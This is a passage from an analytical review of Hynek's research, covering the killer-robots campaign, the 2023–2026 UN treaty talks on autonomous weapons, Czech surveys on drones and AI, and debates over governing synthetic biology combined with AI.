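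They are less convincing on bias. They object that algorithms are not inherently biased because any bias comes from human decisions. That may be true, but skewed training data can still lead a drone to mistake someone for a fighter, and the harm to that person is the same whoever caused the bias.

### Replies from the great powers

Solovyeva and Hynek's best evidence that this mattered is what governments that resisted a treaty said. In 2017 Russia told the UN expert group in Geneva that "the lack of working samples" was the main problem in the discussion. China complained in 2018 that the weapons "still lack a clear and agreed definition" and wanted technical discussions first. Also in 2018, the United States argued that AI could help commanders notice civilians and strike more accurately. In 2020 Christopher Ford, an American assistant secretary of state, mocked the campaign for its "Skynet"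 imagery and asked who wouldn't oppose killer robots of that kind.

The quotations show that opponents found the vagueness convenient, but not that it changed anyone's policy. The American argument about accuracy doesn't depend on the vagueness, so a precise campaign would have received the same answer. A precise definition can also serve the opponents. In 2018 Russia proposed to define fully autonomous weapons as ones that work "without any participation of an operator". This is close to Solovyeva and Hynek's 2018 definition, and a treaty based on it would have left nearly every existing weapon unrestricted.

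Great-power interest is the obvious rival explanation. The states best at making these weapons expect to benefit from them, and any one of them can block a treaty in a forum that decides by consensus. Hynek's power-analytical approach and his work with Solovyeva on small arms both suggest this explanation. In the 2023 article, Hynek and Solovyeva mention the military benefits of autonomous weapons several times but treat them mainly as material for counter-arguments, when those benefits could just as well be the reason for the opposition.

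Great-power opposition explains the deadlock in Geneva, but not why willing states haven't negotiated a treaty elsewhere. The United States, Russia and China also stayed out of the landmine ban, and other states made it without them. Solovyeva and Hynek's point about complexity may help explain the difference. The landmine treaty still got rid of many mines because many ordinary armies had them. It is less clear what states without advanced autonomous weapons would achieve by banning them among themselves.

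### Two proposals for a different strategy

Solovyeva and Hynek "do not counter the argument for banning lethal machine autonomy", and they don't question the campaign's ethical goals. They object to its method of strong stigmatization. They cautiously suggest replacing it with an expert debate within an established institution, aimed at the lowest common denominator, meaning whatever modest rules all sides can accept.

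They say very little about what those rules might be. They also admit that a campaign which weighed the technical pros and cons impartially would face "an endless chain of arguments and counter-arguments" and lose its sense of urgency. Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2019) gives a reason not to leave the matter to experts, which is that governments "never take action without pressure from civil society". Rosert and Sauer partly support this claim, reporting that governments agree almost unanimously that civil society got the weapons onto the UN's arms control agenda.

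Rosert and Sauer had reached a similar diagnosis two and a half years earlier. They compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers and concluded that it had copied its predecessors too closely. Autonomy is more abstract than a mine, and it isn't obvious that every autonomous weapon would break the law of war. But they did not recommend less moral pressure. They made three suggestions:

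- Campaigners should argue that letting a machine kill violates human dignity, in place of the claim that it can't tell civilians from soldiers. Better software might one day answer the second objection, but not the first.
- They should ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon.
- They should stay in the UN forum but challenge its consensus rule and press for a majority vote.

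The second suggestion is better than anything in Solovyeva and Hynek's article, because it avoids much of the problem that worries them. A rule that humans must control the use of force can apply to a drone, a sentry gun or a system built from civilian parts, even if no one agrees which of them is a killer robot. People would still argue about what counts as control. The third suggestion looks weaker, since states that lose a vote can refuse to join the treaty.

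The campaign has moved in this direction. By 2021, as Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge, it had largely dropped the word "fully" from "fully autonomous weapons" and defined the weapons more exactly, by their ability to apply force after activation without further human approval. It now calls for new international law to ensure human control over force. Solovyeva and Hynek thought the key features of the message had persisted, but this underrates the change.

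### The treaty talks, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4. A second passed in December 2024 by 166 to 3 and led to consultations in New York the following May. Support has since levelled off, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the count for October 2026. These votes show that most states are concerned about autonomous weapons, but they do not commit any state to a treaty.

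The main negotiations stayed in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 5 September 2026 its 128 member states agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, after talks overseen by the Netherlands. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and the campaign accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Governments had still agreed on a definition, the issue China had named as an obstacle in 2018.

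The convention's review conference followed in November. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. In 2018 he had called the weapons "morally repugnant" and wanted international law to ban them. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Only 28 had called for a ban in 2019.

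The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November, as The News International reports in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). States agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference president told reporters that some states had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

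Some of this fits Solovyeva and Hynek's argument well. Thirteen years of stigmatization have not produced a ban. Government experts developed the definition slowly, in the kind of institution Solovyeva and Hynek recommended. Support also grew as the request became more modest. A binding instrument may restrict some weapons without banning them, and not all of the 98 states in 2026 were asking for what the 28 had wanted in 2019.

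But the events from September to November are hard to reconcile with the idea that vagueness was the main obstacle. If it had been, the largest opponents should have softened once states had a definition. They went on opposing binding rules, and the last dispute was over how far states would commit themselves. That favours the explanation based on great-power interest. Ten weeks is a short time for governments to change policy, but Russia at least showed no sign of starting to.

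Supporters also didn't have to tone down their moral language to get this far. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that both organizations were still calling for urgent rules in August 2026, warning, "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The expert talks and the moral pressure continued side by side, so an end to the pressure can't explain why the talks worked. Each may have depended on the other.

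The November agreement is close to the lowest common denominator that Solovyeva and Hynek suggested, and campaigners dislike it for that reason. Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing", and the campaign objected to a "watered-down mandate". If states produce rules by late 2028 that change how armies use these weapons, the modest approach will have done better than its critics expect. If they don't, the willing states may negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as Canada led others to do over landmines. The News International reports that some observers and former military officials already want governments to be ready for such a process.

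## Research on drones, biotechnology and public attitudes to AI, 2024 to 2026

While the treaty talks went on, most of Hynek's research moved to other subjects. Charles University lists 19 of his publications from 2024 to 2026, none of them with Solovyeva. Beata Gavurova, of the Technical University of Košice in Slovakia, co-wrote 15. Václav Moravec, of the journalism department at Charles University, co-wrote 13, and Matus Kubak, of the economics faculty in Košice, co-wrote seven. The publications cover the use of ChatGPT, personalized political advertising, election interference, food safety and gambling.

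Hynek had spent his career interviewing officials and reading what governments and campaigners wrote, but much of the new work uses surveys of the general public. It is also less clearly his own, since he is the first author of seven of the 19 publications and Moravec of eight. Hynek wrote three of the four publications without Gavurova with Michal Šenk: *Ukraine and the End of Peacemaking* (2025), which Oliver Richmond also co-wrote, *Three Mistakes Ukraine Must Avoid* (2026), and an article on how NATO and the EU counter information warfare.

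### Drones that guard and drones that kill

The survey closest to Hynek's work on weapons is *Public acceptance of autonomous and remotely piloted drones* (2025), by Hynek, Gavurova, Kubak and Šenk. In Czechia, 1,250 people aged 15 and over completed its 50-item electronic questionnaire. The questions covered remotely piloted and autonomous drones, both in civilian jobs such as monitoring infrastructure and in military operations. They also covered police drones, trust in government and how safe people felt.

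Men were readier than women to accept autonomous drones for critical infrastructure, and women were more often unsure overall. We can't infer much from this about attitudes to autonomous weapons, because a drone that watches a power station doesn't attack anyone. The research probably emphasised infrastructure because it came from a publicly funded project to build an automated system for protecting infrastructure.

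The more relevant result is that university graduates were more critical of lethal drones than other respondents, but had more trust in democratic and expert-led governance. This makes it hard to argue that people object to such drones mainly because they are uneducated. It also gives some support to the expert debate that Solovyeva and Hynek recommended in 2023, since these more critical respondents might be willing to trust it.

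To find out what goes with feeling safe, Hynek and his co-authors used binary logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that have only two values. If p is the probability that a person feels safe, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a characteristic of the person, such as age or agreement with police drones. Each b measures how much the odds of feeling safe change with that characteristic when the others stay the same. People who knew about existing police drone programmes, and people who agreed with them, were more likely to feel safe. Neither age nor active opposition to drones was associated with a significantly lower sense of safety.

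Hynek and his co-authors write that awareness and agreement "significantly enhance" the sense of safety, but a single survey cannot establish this. People who trust the police may both feel safer and approve of police drones because of that trust. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling a random half of respondents about a drone programme and then asking everyone how safe they felt.

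The sample has limits too. Hynek and his co-authors used quotas, recruiting set numbers of people from different groups. This makes a sample resemble the country in the characteristics with quotas, but not necessarily in others. People who avoid technology are less likely to fill in an electronic questionnaire and may well think differently about drones. Even a random sample of 1,250 would have a margin of error of almost three percentage points, and comparisons between smaller groups would be less precise.

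The survey also covers only the Czech Republic. Stolz, Papenfuß and colleagues (2024), in *Harmonized Skies*, surveyed 2,998 people in six European countries and found quite positive attitudes to drones. But they asked about matters like where and how low drones should fly, so their results can't show whether Czech views of lethal drones are typical.

Hynek and his co-authors recommend transparent communication, with outreach aimed at women and less educated people. Transparency is easy to defend, but the case for the outreach is weaker. Being unsure about a new technology is often reasonable, and if better-educated people are more critical of lethal drones, informing the public might increase opposition. The recommendation is also somewhat ironic, because Hynek had studied in his thesis how governments shape what their citizens do and think, and outreach meant to make people comfortable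 with police drones would be an example of this.

### Deepfakes, news and the limits of surveys

*Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence deepfakes* (2025), by Hynek, Gavurova and Kubak, combines a systematic review of earlier research with a comparison of public attitudes in seven European countries, which can show whether an attitude is peculiar to one country. Deepfakes are AI-made images, recordings or videos that imitate real people. The article considers their benefits as well as their risks, which raises a problem familiar from military AI. If the same software can make a film and a fraudulent video, banning it would prevent both, so regulators have to write rules about how people use it.

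In *Human or machine?* (2024), Moravec, Hynek, Marinko Skare, Gavurova and Kubak examined how people perceive AI in journalism and how these views relate to their social and economic circumstances. In a companion article led by Gavurova, some of the same researchers designed a system for assessing how much news content is automated, as a basis for teaching media literacy.

The group used a similar approach outside AI. Hynek, Gavurova and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-based and geo-engineering climate mitigation technologies*, asked a representative sample of 3,007 Czechs about six ways to limit climate change. Respondents strongly favoured planting trees, both where forests had stood before and on new land. They were sceptical about spraying sulphates into the stratosphere and putting mirrors into orbit. Those two methods may deserve the scepticism, but they are much less familiar than forests,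 so opinions about them could change quickly once people learn more or see them in use.

Opinions about AI have some of the same weakness. In *Most Czechs and Slovaks do not use AI*, the journalist Filip Rožánek reports a separate study by the Central European Digital Media Observatory, in which 62% of Czechs and 57% of Slovaks had no practical experience with tools such as ChatGPT. Even so, concern about deepfakes was growing in both countries, which is reasonable because a person can be the victim of a deepfake without ever having made one. But many people who are asked how newspapers should use AI are judging a tool they have never tried.

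How researchers present a technology also affects the answers they get. In *A Drone by Any Other Name* (2018), PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues found that support for drones in the United States depended on the drones' purpose, how trustworthy the user seemed and how the researchers framed the question, but not on what they called the drones. In Italy, Poland and Germany, support for drone strikes fell when the question came with ethical arguments. A government that wants autonomous weapons and a campaign that wants to ban them could therefore both get favourable poll results without saying anything false.

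Purpose did affect support, and "killer robot" states a purpose, unlike a neutral synonym for "drone". The American result on names is therefore not good evidence that the phrase "killer robots" did the campaign little harm.

Surveys can still help regulators by showing which uses of a technology the public tolerates, which groups distrust the authorities and where a new rule is likely to meet resistance. If researchers randomly vary the arguments respondents see, surveys can also show which ones change people's minds. But surveys can't establish whether a drone can distinguish a farmer from a soldier, or who should be held responsible when it fails.

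Surveys also can't show what governments will do. In terms of Hynek's theory, they measure some of the results of productive power, meaning what people have come to regard as acceptable, but not institutional power, such as the consensus rule in Geneva. Campaigners for a treaty have cited opinion polls too, but a state that can block an agreement can ignore public opinion in other countries and may not care much about it at home. Surveys are probably more useful for police drones or AI in newsrooms, where national authorities make the rules and need the public to cooperate.

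### Synthetic biology and AI

Hynek returned to security regulation in *Synthetic biology/AI convergence (SynBioAI)*, his only solo publication from these years. It appeared online in 2025 and in a 2026 issue of *AI & Society*. He treats the combination of the two fields as both a source of security threats and a challenge for regulators.

Synthetic biology means redesigning living things, or parts of them, for a purpose. The OECD's *Synthetic biology, AI and automation* describes its uses in health, agriculture and industry, and reports that researchers increasingly combine it with language models and robotics. The OECD is interested in faster innovation, wider access and safety. These aims can conflict, because wider access may also help someone who wants to do harm.

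People disagree about how much AI adds to that danger. One common worry is "de-skilling", the idea that AI lets people do things that used to require years of training. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments based on this idea overestimate the importance of explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and underestimate both tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, and the difficulty of making a whole programme work. On this view, governments should focus on stopping dangerous groups from gaining expertise and putting the parts together, rather than regulating new technology by default.

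This is a good argument against treating every advance in AI as an advance in weapons, but a weaker one against restricting AI models. Tacit knowledge is an obstacle only as long as machines can't supply it or do the work themselves, and nobody knows how long that will be. Governments can also restrict the most dangerous uses of AI while watching for dangerous groups.

Biological weapons are already unacceptable and illegal, unlike the autonomous weapons Hynek had studied. Campaigners have spent more than a decade trying to make those "killer robots" unacceptable. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons "whatever their origin or method of production", so one designed with AI would be just as illegal as any other. But the convention has no inspectors to check compliance and no rules written for companies that build AI models.

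RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* supports the view that there is a gap. It describes the convention as older than current AI and poorly suited to it, and adds that scientists and policymakers don't know how much harm the most capable models could enable. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone drafting a treaty, because states would have to agree on limits without knowing where the danger begins.

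Many of the parts have ordinary civilian uses, as with Hynek and Solovyeva's composite weapons. A government therefore has to control access to software, laboratory equipment and biological materials and look for signs of misuse, which requires companies and laboratories to cooperate.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) interviewed more than 30 experts and recommended an international "AI-Bio Forum" to develop guardrails for AI models. The forum would resemble the expert debate that Solovyeva and Hynek wanted for autonomous weapons, and it may have a better chance with biology because governments don't openly defend biological weapons as a way to win wars. RAND and NTI also brought together about 25 experts from government, industry and research during the 2025 AI summit in Paris, so the two organizations' views are not entirely independent.

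*Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026) describes a split over whether rules should be mandatory. American and international supporters of mandatory rules, some of whom look to the nuclear industry's strict liability as a model, disagree with German scholars who favour ethical oversight and voluntary measures to raise awareness. The paper calls for governance that anticipates threats instead of reacting to each new one. It reports progress in screening orders for synthetic DNA, but finds that international bodies still lack clear mandates and the capacity to enforce common standards.

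The case for mandatory rules is stronger than the case for voluntary ones. A voluntary scheme works well for companies that already want to be careful, but a company that ignores it can save money and win customers whom others have turned away. Mandatory national rules have the same weakness if customers can order from abroad, so it is important to harmonize them across countries. Getting states to agree is slow work, and it is as hard to avoid in biology as it has been in Geneva.
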